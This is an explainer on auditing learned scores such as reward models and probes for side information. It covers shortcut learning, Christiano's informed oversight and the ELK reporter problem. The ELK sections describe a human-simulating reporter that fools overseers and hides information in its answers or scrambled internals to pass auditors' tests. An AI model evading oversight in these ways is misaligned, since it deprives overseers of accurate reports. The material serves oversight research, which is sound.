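# Auditing a learned score by what else it predicts

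## Learned scores and the information they carry beyond their target

A learned score is a number that a trained model, called the scorer, gives to an input. The score is meant to track some property of the input, called the target, such as the helpfulness of a chatbot's reply or the chance of winning from a chess position. Developers use learned scores to train AI systems and to monitor deployed ones.

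A learned score usually contains information about more than its target. A helpfulness score usually also contains some information about the reply's length, and a pneumonia score for chest X-rays may indicate which hospital took the image. Length and hospital are side attributes, which are properties other than the target that might be reflected in the score or in the scorer's activations. Activations are the numbers a neural network computes between input and output. Side information is the information about side attributes in the score or the activations. Auditing a score means finding side information, measuring it and working out whether it does harm.

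### Four kinds of scorer

Reward models help train most chatbots. To build one, a developer collects pairs of replies to the same prompt, has people or another AI mark the better reply in each pair, and trains a network to give that reply a higher number. The developer then uses these numbers to train the chatbot. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes the usual network as a pretrained language model whose final layer, which predicted words, has been replaced with one that outputs a single number.

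The Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons, connects the choices to the numbers. If r(x, y) is the score of reply y to prompt x, then

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a lead of 1 point gives 0.73 and a lead of 3 gives 0.95. Training adjusts r to make the recorded choices as probable as possible by minimising the average of −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). This formula has no term for helpfulness, so anything that separates chosen replies from rejected ones will lower the loss.

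*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) points out that adding any constant to all of a reward model's scores for a given prompt doesn't change the fit, so only the differences between those scores matter. An auditor should therefore compare replies to the same prompt, since a correlation across prompts may reflect only the arbitrary constants. *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) argues that the automatic metrics researchers use to grade generated text do the same job as reward models and are also prone to spurious correlations.

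A value function estimates how well things will go from a given state. For example, a chess program might estimate that White will win 70% of the time from a particular position.

A concept score measures how strongly an input shows something people have a name for, such as webbed feet in a photo of a bird. Concept bottleneck models first compute a set of these scores, then use them to predict an answer, such as the bird's species.

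A probe is a small model that reads a property from another model's activations. In the linear case the score is

s(x) = w·h(x),

where h(x) is the vector of activations for input x and w is a vector of learned weights. To build a truth probe, a developer records the activations for many true and false statements and fits w so that the true ones score higher. With w = (2, −1) and h(x) = (1.5, 0.5), the score is 3 − 0.5 = 2.5.

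The formula for a probe's score shows how information other than its target gets in. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, rewrote a language model's activations with a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents each activation as a combination of a few features out of many. If feature i has strength fᵢ and direction dᵢ, and w is the probe's weight vector, the score is roughly the sum of fᵢ(w·dᵢ). Every active feature whose direction is not at right angles to w therefore changes the score. Their autoencoder had 16,384 features, so truth is very unlikely to be the only one that lines up with w.

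### Why training leaves side information behind

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) is the classic account. It attributes many odd failures of neural networks to shortcuts, which are decision rules that work on the training data and on ordinary test data but fail on data where the rule no longer matches the target. In its toy example, a small network learns to tell stars from moons. During training, the stars always sit at the top right or bottom left of the image, and the moons in the other two corners. The network does very well on new images made in the same way, but falls to chance once the shapes can appear anywhere, because it had learned location. At least three rules fitted the training images equally well (shape, location and the number of white pixels), and no test on similar images could have shown which one the network was using.

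The same thing happened with real patients. A pneumonia classifier did well on X-rays from the hospitals it was trained on and surprisingly badly on X-rays from elsewhere. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token that appeared on the scans, and used how common pneumonia was there in its predictions.

Confounds of this sort have two origins, which the survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) calls world-induced and sampling-induced. The link between waterbirds and water backgrounds is world-induced, because waterbirds spend more time near water and even a representative collection of photographs would show it. A photographer's signature that appears only on the waterbird pictures is a sampling-induced confound. Better sampling can remove the signature confound, but removing the background confound requires deliberately making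 the data less like the world. In preference data for reward models, common confounds include length, formatting, confidence markers and template-like phrases, according to *DynaCF* (2026).

Value functions also learn confounds. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game that rewards only reaching a coin, and always put the coin at the far right of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent generally ran past it to the end. Its value function had also learned to value the end of the level, which is a poor predictor of the coin's location once the coin can be anywhere.

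Some confounds are invisible, such as the traces that cameras and image compression leave in pixels. In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave each class of object its own JPEG setting and varied how often a training image used its class's setting. When setting and class were uncorrelated, a linear classifier predicted the setting from the trained network's features barely better than chance. Its accuracy rose with the correlation, and the camera's make and aperture also became predictable from the features, though nobody had tied them to the labels.

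Confounded labels are only part of the explanation, because most scorers start out as copies of a pretrained model. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) starts from two reward models that one developer trained on the same preference data. When scoring one-word answers to a prompt asking for the greatest thing ever, the model built on Google's Gemma gave its top scores to variants of "Love", and the one built on Meta's Llama gave them to variants of "Freedom". Across ten leading reward models and 54 prompts, Llama-based models similarly ranked words about individual achievement higher, while Gemma-based models favored words about relationships.

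Christian and colleagues then trained their own pairs of reward models with identical data and settings. In the run they followed most closely, the gap between the paired models was widest at the start, narrowed, and levelled off about a third of the way through without closing. Bringing the Llama and Gemma versions close together took roughly 100,000 preference pairs, which still did not close the gap between either one and a version built on Qwen, a Chinese model. They tested few base models and mostly one-word answers, so the exact figure may not hold for other models or longer answers. Even so, a reward model can evidently carry values that did not come from its raters.

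Even with the same architecture and data, the labels don't fully determine the learned score. Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five language models that differed only in their random seed and fine-tuned each one five times, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. The 25 had similar accuracy on held-out data. For one size, accuracy on summaries averaged 69.3% with a standard deviation of 0.7 points. Yet when two reward models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 candidate outputs, they disagreed more than half the time. Some of this disagreement is harmless, since several of the 16 summaries may be about equally good. But reward models from other pretraining runs rated the winner markedly lower than the model that had picked it did. An overseer can't tell from accuracy alone which of these reward models is in use.

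### Which feature a network relies on

To help explain which rule training finds when several fit, *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) separates two properties of a feature. Predictivity is how often the feature indicates the right label, written ρ = Pr(y = sign(z)) for a feature z and a label y of +1 or −1. Availability is how easily a network can extract the feature from the input.

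Their artificial data contained a core feature that was right 90% of the time and a shortcut feature that was right less often, with an amplification factor to make either one louder. They then compared each network with the statistically optimal classifier:

shortcut bias = reliance of the network − reliance of the optimal classifier,

on a scale from −1 to 1. With equally predictive features, the networks leaned on the louder one. With enough amplification they leaned on the louder one even when it was less predictive, and one network reached a bias of 0.53. More depth made the bias worse.

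For a wide two-layer network with the common ReLU activation, Hermann and colleagues also derive that the dominant feature is the one with the larger product aμ, where a is the amplification and μ grows with predictivity ρ through ρ = ½(1 + erf(μ/√2)). A feature that is right 90% of the time has μ ≈ 1.28, and one that is right 85% of the time has μ ≈ 1.04. The less predictive feature therefore dominates once its amplification exceeds the other's by a factor of about 1.24, the ratio of the two μ values. The derivation relies on several approximations, so real thresholds will differ, but the required advantage in amplification is small. The effect vanishes in a purely linear network. A linear probe can still be affected, because it reads activations from a deep nonlinear network that has already amplified some features more than others.

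Image classifiers show a similar effect. Hermann and colleagues trained a standard classifier to recognise birds, keeping the bird 99% predictive of the label while varying how predictive the background was. As the background became more predictive, accuracy fell on pictures where the bird and background indicated different labels, by much more than it would for an optimal classifier. Making the bird larger or removing the background's colour brought accuracy back up.

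*Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026) tests whether this carries over to transformers, the architecture of today's reward models. It uses features whose complexity can be set exactly. The label depends on whether a hidden subset of the input bits contains an odd number of ones, and longer strings make the feature harder to find. Compared with simpler networks, the transformers coped better with noise but had trouble learning complex features that were highly predictive, even with plenty of data. This evidence is limited because the data are synthetic and Paren did not match the two kinds of network for size. Still, it suggests that an audit should check for simple features, such as a text's length, before complex ones, such as whether its argument is sound.

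### Predicting, carrying and using

People often confuse three questions about a side attribute: whether the score predicts it, whether someone can read it from the scorer's activations, and whether changing it changes the score. The scorer carries side information if the answer to either of the first two is yes, and it uses that information if the answer to the third is yes.

A score's correlation with a feature does not show whether the scorer uses that feature. Suppose the quality q and length l of a reply each have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and their correlation is 0.6 because good replies tend to be longer. A scorer with r = q has a correlation of 0.6 with length, although adding length without changing quality leaves the score unchanged. A scorer with r = q − 0.6l has a covariance with length of 0.6 − 0.6 = 0, so its correlation with length is also zero, even though each extra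 standard deviation of length lowers the score by 0.6 when quality is fixed. A correlation check would therefore flag the first scorer, which ignores length, and miss the length penalty in the second.

A probe can also succeed on activations that don't affect a model's answer, and do poorly on activations that do. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained probes to read the object count at each layer of an image model that counts objects. They also tested whether the model's answer changed when they transplanted activations from a picture with two objects into a run on a picture with one. In the final layers, a probe could read the count from the patches containing objects with over 90% accuracy, but transplanting those patches did not change the answer. In the middle layers, the probes did much worse, but a transplant changed the answer from 1 to 2. The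 study used one small model and simple drawings, which is enough for a counterexample. A probe may also succeed by detecting something that merely correlates with the property, as word frequency does with part of speech (*Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026).

Stojnić and colleagues tested whether a network's features carry information about compression and camera settings separately from whether that information affects recognition. To test the effect of compression, they classified each test image by its nearest neighbours, first when it shared its JPEG compression with examples of its own class, then when it shared it with examples of other classes. The difference in accuracy shows how much compression interferes with recognition. They ran a similar test for camera settings on networks they had trained on web images. In those networks, stronger correlations in the training data clearly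 increased the interference, but the results on how well a probe could read the settings from the features were inconclusive, so a probe alone would have missed the effect.

A score can carry side information without being faulty. A perfect pneumonia score would partly predict fever, because people with pneumonia often have one. This makes fever an expected correlate, meaning a side attribute that even a perfect score would partly predict. An auditor wants to isolate the excess, which is the information the score carries about fever beyond what pneumonia itself carries. Hermann and colleagues subtract the optimal classifier's reliance on a shortcut feature for a similar reason, because even the best possible classifier relies on the shortcut to some degree when core and shortcut features correlate.

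Whether a correlation is unwanted depends on the purpose as well as on the statistics. Bell and Wang (2026), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, give the example of tides and bright nights. Both follow the moon and neither causes the other, but the brightness of the night still predicts the tide fairly well, which is enough for some purposes. According to Stojnić and colleagues, the camera traces that interfere with recognising objects also partly explain why some image models are good at spotting AI-generated pictures.

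An audit begins with a written statement of what a perfect score would predict. The overseer measures what the actual score predicts beyond that, checks the scorer's activations for attributes that the score does not show, and searches for correlates that nobody thought to list. The overseer then runs experiments that change an attribute and record what happens to the score. After that, the overseer can judge which dependences will matter when another system is trained to raise the score, fix those, and audit the repaired scorer from the start.

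## Why an overseer needs to know what a heuristic implies

In *Towards formalizing universality* (2019), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave an argument against skipping the audit and treating a scorer as a black box with a good record. The argument concerns systems that search through many simple programs, keep one that predicts the known answers well, and run it on new cases. Training a scorer is a search of this kind, over settings of a network's weights instead of programs.

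The program that survives the search may reach its answers in steps, and those steps are probably informative too. Suppose a classifier labels photographs, and partway through it computes a number that is high when the picture contains a curve typical of dogs. In Christiano's loose sense, the classifier "believes" that the curve is present. Its good record supports this intermediate conclusion as well as the final label, since a number unrelated to anything in the pictures would not have helped to predict the labels. A more sophisticated classifier might infer a good deal about the scene before it outputs "dog". An overseer who ignores these intermediate conclusions because nobody can explain the heuristics misses information about the picture that the classifier uses.

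However, a good record doesn't show what an intermediate conclusion is about. The small network that told stars from moons by their position also had an excellent record. Its activations carried accurate information about position, so an overseer who thought they were about shape would have been wrong.

### Informed oversight

The gap matters most when the overseer's judgement is also the reward. In Christiano's example, an agent is asked to write something original but copies from a book instead. The overseer may read and write better than the agent, but it does not know which book the agent used and cannot search them all, so it rewards the copied text as original. Christiano calls the problem of closing this gap informed oversight.

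Arbital's *Informed oversight* (2016), an entry on a reference site about AI alignment, gives further cases in which the overseer is smarter than the agent and still fails. In one, the agent solves a Sudoku puzzle that has many solutions and hands over only part of its answer. The overseer can also solve the puzzle but usually finds a different solution, so it can't tell whether the agent's part belongs to a complete one. In another, the agent must produce cat pictures that contain no hidden messages. The overseer can't tell which pictures are clean, so it has to give them all the same score. A comment on the entry notes that the Sudoku agent can prove its answer is good by showing the rest of it, whereas a short proof can show that a picture contains a message but not that it is free of them.

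An overseer who knew everything the agent knew would not have this problem. Let U(a) be the true value of action a, and let the reward be the overseer's best estimate of that value, r(a) = 𝔼¹[U(a)]. If the agent picks a₁ over a₂ because r(a₁) > r(a₂), the overseer expects a₁ to be better. Anyone who still trusts the overseer's estimates after learning what the agent's computation implies must expect the same. The argument assumes that the agent picks the action with the higher reward, which training does not guarantee in new situations.

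### Epistemic dominance

Christiano needs a way to compare two sets of beliefs to make "knows everything the agent knows" precise. Requiring the overseer to be more accurate on every question would be too strict, because even learning a true fact makes a person less accurate about some things. For example, hearing that a patient has a cough raises the estimated chance of pneumonia, even if the patient only has a cold. The definition therefore compares beliefs from the viewpoint of a particular observer.

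Write 𝔼¹[X] for the overseer's estimate of a quantity X, 𝔼²[X] for the estimate implied by the system under oversight, and 𝔼 for the observer's own expectations. Let Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²) be a piece of information about the two sets of estimates. The overseer epistemically dominates the system if

𝔼[X | Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)] = 𝔼[𝔼¹[X] | Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)]

for every bounded quantity X and every "nice" Φ, which roughly means one that depends on only finitely many estimates. In words, whatever the observer learns about the two sets of beliefs, the observer's best guess at X is the same as their best guess at what the overseer thinks X is.

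Suppose the overseer puts a patient's chance of pneumonia at 20%, while an X-ray classifier's activations imply 70%. If the overseer dominates the classifier, an observer who hears both figures settles on 20%, trusting that the overseer has already taken into account whatever led to the 70%. If the observer would instead settle on 40%, they think the classifier's activations contain information the overseer missed.

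Christiano calls a family of overseers ascription universal if, for every system, the matching overseer dominates all the beliefs that any reasonable method would ascribe to that system. No fixed overseer could do this for arbitrarily complex systems, so the overseer grows with the system and ideally stays only slightly more powerful. In the practical version, the overseer can also study the system's weights, activations and training data. One candidate is a debate, before a human judge, between AIs that share the system's weights and activations. Christiano did not think any practical candidate would be universal without further ideas.

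The definition depends awkwardly on the observer. A commenter objected that the observer may know something the overseer can't, such as a random number the observer has just thought of. The commenter suggested a weaker condition, that once the observer knows the overseer's estimate of X, further information about the two sets of beliefs should not change the observer's mind. A reply showed that this doesn't help. Suppose the overseer and the system both know that Z₀ = 10 and Z₁ = 20, and a secret bit determines which of the two X equals. Only the observer knows that the bit is 1. The overseer, unsure of the bit, estimates X at 15. When the observer hears that the system puts Z₁ at 20, the observer concludes that X is 20, so the weaker condition fails even though the system knew nothing the overseer didn't.

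Christiano accepts that universality holds only from somebody's point of view. A company's engineers might justifiably believe that their overseer misses nothing, while a user with different knowledge disagrees. Christiano considers this a flaw in the definition and hopes for a better one.

### Bridging hypotheses

Even an overseer with full access to a system's internals may not know what they mean. Christiano's most detailed example is a program that forecasts yes-or-no events, such as whether the stock market will go up today. It fills in a square table of numbers, A, and outputs the top left entry. Behind the table stand events X(0), X(1), X(2) and so on, each equal to 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. The entry A(i, j) plays the part of 𝔼[X(i)X(j)], the probability that events i and j both happen, so the diagonal holds the probability of each event alone. The program makes the table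 obey rules that real probabilities would obey:

- When the context settles that event i happens, the chance that i and j both happen is just the chance of j, so A(i, j) must equal A(j, j).
- When events i and j can't both happen without event k, the entry A(i, j) can be no larger than A(i, k).
- No weighted sum of the events may have a negative expected square, which makes the table positive semidefinite.

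Many tables satisfy these rules, and the program chooses the one with the largest log determinant, a single number computed from the whole table.

A table for two events might have 0.60 and 0.35 in its first row and 0.35 and 0.40 in its second. The user sees only the forecast, a 60% chance that the market rises. If the second event is a cut in interest rates, the table also implies a 40% chance of a cut, and an 87.5% chance (0.35/0.40) that the market rises if the cut happens. If the program forecasts well, these other figures are probably useful. But the rows have no labels, so the overseer has to work out that the second row is about interest rates.

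A bridging hypothesis is a guess at how a system's internals correspond to facts in the world. Christiano's overseer searches over these hypotheses and judges them as a Bayesian would, by how simple they are and how much they explain. Suppose the table obeys 40 constraints that take 10 bits each to write down, or 400 bits in all, and a bridging hypothesis that takes 150 bits accounts for all of them. If each extra bit halves a hypothesis's prior probability, the bridging hypothesis has a prior 2²⁵⁰ times that of the bare list of constraints.

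The bridge also has to be more than a convenient description of the program. An overseer could suppose that the constraints match facts about interest rates by coincidence, and that the program forecasts well by a separate coincidence. Or it could suppose that tables with a high log determinant, read through the bridge, tend to describe the real world. Because the second explanation accounts for both the constraints and the good forecasts, Christiano hopes it will be the simpler one exactly when people would accept the bridge on reflection.

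Other programs need less of this work. If a program reasons from stated axioms, such as "Bob's eyes are more likely to twitch when he is lying", the overseer can follow the deductions, see that the axioms predict the data well, and come to believe them. A program that simulates a room atom by atom falls in between. It implies a great deal about Alice and Bob, who are in the room, but the overseer can work out those implications only by translating facts about atoms into facts about people.

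Christiano hoped that finding the bridge between a low-level program and high-level facts would not be much harder than finding the program, since a low-level model that explains many high-level facts must already encode part of the correspondence. He calls this idea speculative, and he had no formal model of the Bayesian reasoning it relies on. Auditors routinely face the same problem, though. Anyone who labels an activation "curve" or "formal tone" is proposing a bridging hypothesis, and should believe it only if it explains more than the examples that suggested it.

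### Which beliefs count

The least formal part of the definition is the phrase "any reasonable method". A chess program's moves can be read as showing which positions it believes are strong, if we assume it is trying to win, or what it believes a human would do, if we assume it is trying to play like one. Christiano wants the overseer to match both sets of beliefs, and excludes only methods that do the hard work themselves. For example, a program that answers "yes" to everything will be right when asked whether Fermat's Last Theorem is true, but a method that credits it with knowing the theorem is supplying the mathematics itself. Probes raise the same difficulty, because a powerful enough probe can compute a property that the network never computed.

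One commenter asked whether a program that adds two numbers has beliefs about the rules of addition, or whether an image converter has a belief about which format is better. The reply was that it makes little difference, because an arbitrary fixed belief is easy to dominate, and a system becomes hard to dominate only when its computation makes its beliefs accurate. Another commenter raised the deeper problem that nobody can deduce an agent's beliefs from its outputs without first assuming how rational it is, so the interpreter partly decides what the beliefs are. Christiano's approach reduces this problem by requiring the overseer to match every reasonable interpretation, but someone must still decide which interpretations are reasonable.

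Finding out what information a system contains is a smaller task than fully understanding the system. Christiano gives the example of linear regression, which probably contains nothing its user doesn't know, even though fitting a regression is much easier than designing a linear model by hand. The example is convincing for a regression on a few named inputs, such as age and blood pressure, but not for a linear probe on a network's activations. The probe's formula is just as simple, but its inputs are values computed by a large network, and the user may not know what most of them mean.

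In *Nuances with ascription universality* (2019), Evan Hubinger imagined replacing an AI system that deceives its programmers with a lookup table of every output the system would have given. The table would produce the same deceptive outputs, but searching its internals would reveal no hidden beliefs because it does no reasoning. Hubinger thought something similar could happen in practice when a powerful system trains a simpler one, because the reasoning behind the simpler system's outputs would have taken place during training. Christiano replied that the table alone is easy to dominate, and that the overseer should be trying to dominate the process that produced it.

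Hubinger adds that complete transparency about a finished network might therefore not be enough. Reward models have a milder version of this problem. Some of their values come from the pretrained model they are built on, so an overseer who studied only the preference data would not find the source of those values.

### Direct translators and human simulators

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (ELK; Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) turns the search for a bridge into a training problem. ELK means training a model to report information it has about things its developers can't observe. In the paper's main example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault. A network called the predictor takes a camera recording and a plan and predicts what the camera will show next. People then favour plans whose predicted video looks good. Some of those plans would let a thief cover the camera with a screen that shows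 the diamond still in place. To predict that video correctly, the predictor must somehow represent the screen.

The developers therefore add a reporter, a scorer that reads the predictor's activations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" They can train it only on cases simple enough for people to be sure of the answer. At least two kinds of reporter do equally well on those cases:

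- The direct translator converts the predictor's representation into human concepts. If the predictor represents what is at each point in space, the translator finds the point that holds the diamond and checks whether it is inside the vault. It is a bridging hypothesis in working form.
- The human simulator takes the predicted video and works out what a person watching it would believe.

When a screen hides the theft, the direct translator answers "no" and the human simulator answers "yes". Human belief is a side attribute of the reporter's answers. Ordinary test data can't expose a reporter that relies on it as a shortcut, because people supply the labels.

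Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove two results about this choice in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. If the evaluator's mistakes during training follow a learnable pattern, every agent that performs optimally will imitate the evaluator. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, a training method that is indifferent between equally capable agents may still produce the imitator. The second result does not establish how likely this is. It also covers only methods that judge agents by their behaviour, so it may still be possible to tell the two reporters apart by their internals.

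Christiano and colleagues looked for a penalty that would favour the translator over the human simulator. Penalizing complexity seemed promising, because a human simulator has to contain a whole model of how people think. But that model has a fixed size, while the translator may have to become more complicated as the predictor grows and its concepts move further from human ones. For a large enough predictor, the penalty could therefore favour the simulator. This also weakens the 2019 hope that bridges would be easy to find.

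### Testing a reporter by what else it helps predict

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center, where Christiano and Xu worked, offered prizes for better ideas. Its *ELK prize results* sort most of the 197 proposals into families and give a counterexample to each family. The proposals in several families test a reporter by what another model can predict with the reporter's help.

One heuristic rewards a reporter for giving answers that help a second AI system, for example in guessing the predictor's activations. Honest answers should help because they convey what is happening. But a dishonest reporter can hide information in its wording, or in arbitrary answers to questions that people can't check. Restricting the reporter to short, mutually consistent answers makes this harder. Even then, the reporter could encode information in its answers about facts that no observation settles, such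 as events on the far side of the moon.

Another family of proposals compresses the predictor's state before the reporter sees it. The compressed version must contain enough information to answer questions, but not enough for another model to reconstruct the video, since a human simulator needs the video. In the counterexample, the simulation moves into the compressor, which computes what a person would believe and passes on only that. The Center was unsure whether any network could do this efficiently, and thought the proposal made dishonest reporting harder.

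Christiano and colleagues had already considered how a reporter behaves when someone swaps in a different predictor. A direct translator depends on the details of one predictor and should produce gibberish with another. A human simulator needs only the video, so it should work with many predictors, and training could penalize a reporter more heavily the more predictors it works with. A human simulator can escape this penalty by spot-checking a few of the predictor's activations and answering nonsensically if the activations are not as expected. These checks are easy if the predictor is simple to describe, as a physics simulation with many atoms and few laws would be.

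The most direct proposal penalises a reporter whose internals help to predict what people will believe. In one version, an auxiliary model receives the reporter's activations and tries to predict human behaviour. The training loss might then be

L = L(answers) + λG,

where L(answers) measures errors on the training questions, G is how much the activations improve the auxiliary model's predictions, and λ sets the weight of the penalty.

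People are right about many things, so even a perfectly honest reporter's answers would predict much of what people believe. The penalty should apply only to predictive power beyond that. The proposals therefore use cases where people are uncertain, or ask the auxiliary model to predict something else about people, such as how uncertain they think they are.

The Center's counterexample is a human simulator with scrambled internals. Cryptographers study ways to obfuscate a program so that it gives the same outputs but nobody can extract anything useful from its code. The Center notes that much weaker scrambling would defeat these proposals. Suppose a human simulator has a complexity of 10 units, scrambling adds 5, and a direct translator has a complexity of 100. The scrambled simulator answers the training questions correctly, doesn't help the auxiliary model, and is still far simpler than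 the translator, so training that penalises complexity as well as G will select it.

This is a worst case, and the Center offers no evidence that ordinary training produces such a network. The risk also depends on how the overseer uses the test. When the penalty is part of the training loss, training favours human simulators from which the auxiliary model can't extract the information. If the overseer only tests a finished reporter and never trains against the result, that pressure doesn't arise, although the information may still be hard to extract for other reasons.

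A positive result calls for further investigation because it might come from a human simulator or from an honest reporter that has read activations from which the video can be reconstructed. A negative result shows only that one auxiliary model, with limited data and computing power, could not find the information. This is weak evidence that the information is absent, because a direct translator and a scrambled human simulator can both produce a negative result.

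Some researchers have instead tried to change what the reporter learns to imitate. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) trains a language model on judgements from overseers of varying quality, labelled by quality, and then asks it to answer as if for an ideal evaluator. In 2022, the Alignment Research Center had described a problem with proposals of this type. The simplest way for a model to fit such data may be to learn how each real overseer produced its judgements. Nothing in the data would then determine what the model does when the label describes an overseer who never existed.

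## Stating what the score should and should not predict

Every good score correlates with some other things, just as an honest reporter's answers correlate with human beliefs. The overseer should decide which correlations to expect before looking for any, since people can explain almost any correlation afterwards. For example, they can explain a helpfulness score that rises with length by saying that thorough replies are longer, or one that falls with length by saying that concise replies are clearer.

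### Lessons from psychological testing

Psychologists have the same problem because they score people on constructs, which are qualities, such as anxiety, that nobody can observe directly. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) argued that a construct gets its meaning from the laws connecting it to other things. They called these laws a nomological network. To show that a test measures anxiety, a psychologist works out what the network predicts about the scores and checks whether the scores fit those predictions.

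In their example, scores on test X correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear they have failed an exam. X might measure anxiety or academic ambition. In further studies, X correlates 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and 0.68 with an established anxiety scale, which fits anxiety. X hardly correlates with social class, vocational aims or values, so ambition is an unlikely explanation.

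An expected correlation can also be too strong. Items on a children's intelligence test should correlate with age, but Cronbach and Meehl would suspect an item that correlated 0.95 with age among elementary school children. A prediction should therefore include the correlation's rough size as well as its direction.

Correlations can sometimes put bounds on how much of a score's variance reflects its target. Suppose we define creativity as independent of knowledge, and a creativity test correlates 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge. The square of a correlation is the share of variance that two measures have in common, so at least 16% of the creativity test's reliable variance is unrelated to creativity. If the test also correlates 0.60 with a laboratory task that requires some creativity, then perhaps 36% or more of its variance reflects creativity. The share that reflects creativity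 would then be between 36% and 84%, though the lower figure is tentative because the test and the task may have something else in common.

Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, turned these ideas into a procedure. A test has convergent validity if it agrees with other ways of measuring the same trait. It has discriminant validity if it does not correlate too highly with measures of traits it is supposed to differ from. To check both, a psychologist measures several traits by several methods and tabulates all the correlations. Two measures of the same trait should correlate more strongly than two measures of different traits, even when the different traits are measured by the same method.

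Many tests failed. In a 1934 study, schoolchildren rated each other's courtesy and honesty, and a word-association test measured the same traits. The children's ratings of courtesy correlated 0.74 with their ratings of honesty, but only 0.13 with courtesy on the word test. The ratings seem to have reflected the method, perhaps a general impression of each child, much more than courtesy.

AI benchmarks have a similar problem. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared how 56 benchmarks ranked 53 models. Having the same scoring format predicted how similar two benchmarks' rankings were better than claiming to measure the same concept did. Rankings by accuracy on BBQ, a test of social bias, were closer to rankings on reasoning benchmarks than to those on other bias benchmarks. One BBQ item says that Maria and John often go to the gym and asks who is strong.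 The right answer is that the question is unanswerable, and a model can miss it through prejudice or poor reasoning.

Some expected differences did appear. Models that ranked high on benchmarks for refusing harmful requests tended strongly to rank low on benchmarks for not refusing harmless ones, as the developers of the second kind had intended. Desai and colleagues caution that weak agreement between safety benchmarks may only mean that concepts such as bias have several dimensions. Their comparison also doesn't remove the effect of general ability, which could make benchmarks for different skills agree.

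### Writing the statement

The overseer first defines the target precisely enough for someone else to disagree with the definition. Cronbach and Meehl imagine two people who use the word "aggressiveness" differently. The first means only open assault, while the second also includes repressed hostility. Evidence that convinces the second person that a test measures aggressiveness will convince the first that it doesn't. Even psychologists often neglect this work. Schimmack writes in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few of them test their measures against a nomological network, so nobody knows how valid many popular measures are.

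The overseer then lists attributes, with a prediction for each. For the pneumonia score, part of the list might look like this:

| Attribute | Should a perfect score predict it? | What would be a warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Fever | Yes, moderately | The score differs by fever among patients who all have pneumonia |
| Hospital | Slightly, if pneumonia is more common at some hospitals | The score differs by hospital among patients with the same diagnosis |
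| Metal token on the scan | Only as far as it indicates the hospital | Any further relation |
| Extent of the infection | Depends on whether the target is presence or severity | A strong relation when the target is presence alone |

Each entry needs a reason, because different reasons call for different checks. Bell and Wang found that researchers object to a correlation on four grounds: it is irrelevant to the task, it won't hold on new data, a person doing the task would not use it, or it causes harm. All four could apply to the metal token. An overseer concerned that the correlation won't hold on new data can test the score on X-rays from another hospital, while one concerned about harm has to find out which patients the score gets wrong.

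The statement should also include changes that ought to move the score, because a scorer that gives every input the same number would pass any test that only checks for responses to side attributes. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested seven AI judges on whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence. They set the judges' thresholds so that verdicts stayed the same for at least 90% of edits that left the right answer unchanged. At those thresholds, verdicts stayed the same for 94.5% of such edits, but changed for only 31.9% of edits that changed the right answer. Which edits should matter depends on what the score is meant to measure. Making a text more formal should not affect a verdict about evidence, but it may well affect one about tone.

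### Excess information

To turn the statement into a test, the overseer needs a measure of what the score reveals about an attribute beyond what the target reveals. Let S be the score, A the side attribute and Y the target. The excess information is the conditional mutual information

I(S; A | Y) = H(A | Y) − H(A | S, Y).

H(A | Y) is how uncertain someone who knows the target still is about the attribute, and H(A | S, Y) is how uncertain they are once they also know the score. The unit is the bit, the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. For a yes-or-no attribute with probability p, the uncertainty is

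H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

The excess is zero when, among cases with the same target value, the score tells us nothing about the attribute.

Suppose half of a group of patients have pneumonia (Y = 1) and half don't (Y = 0). Let A be fever, which occurs in 80% of the patients with pneumonia and 20% of the others. Before seeing a score, we have 1 bit of uncertainty about fever. A perfect score is equivalent to the diagnosis, so seeing it reduces that uncertainty to H(0.2) = 0.72 bits. The perfect score therefore carries 0.28 bits about fever, and none of this is excess, because the score adds nothing about fever once we know the diagnosis.

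Two scorers are each 80% accurate. One copies whether the patient has a fever. The other gives the right diagnosis except for random errors in 20% of cases, which occur regardless of fever.

| Score | Accuracy | Information about fever | Excess information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 0.28 bits | 0 bits |
| Copies fever | 80% | 1.00 bit | 0.72 bits |
| Random 20% errors | 80% | 0.10 bits | 0 bits |

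Knowing the diagnosis leaves 0.72 bits of uncertainty about fever. The copying scorer's score removes all of that uncertainty, while the score from the scorer with random errors removes none.

The 0.28 bits that a perfect score carries are the wrong baseline for an inaccurate score, which carries less information about everything related to its target, including the expected correlates. Subtracting 0.28 bits from what the actual score carries happens to give the right answer for the copying scorer, but it gives −0.18 bits for the scorer with random errors.

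Conditioning on the target also exposes the hidden length penalty in the score r = q − 0.6l, where q is a reply's quality and l its length. The score had no correlation with length overall, but it predicts length exactly among replies of equal quality.

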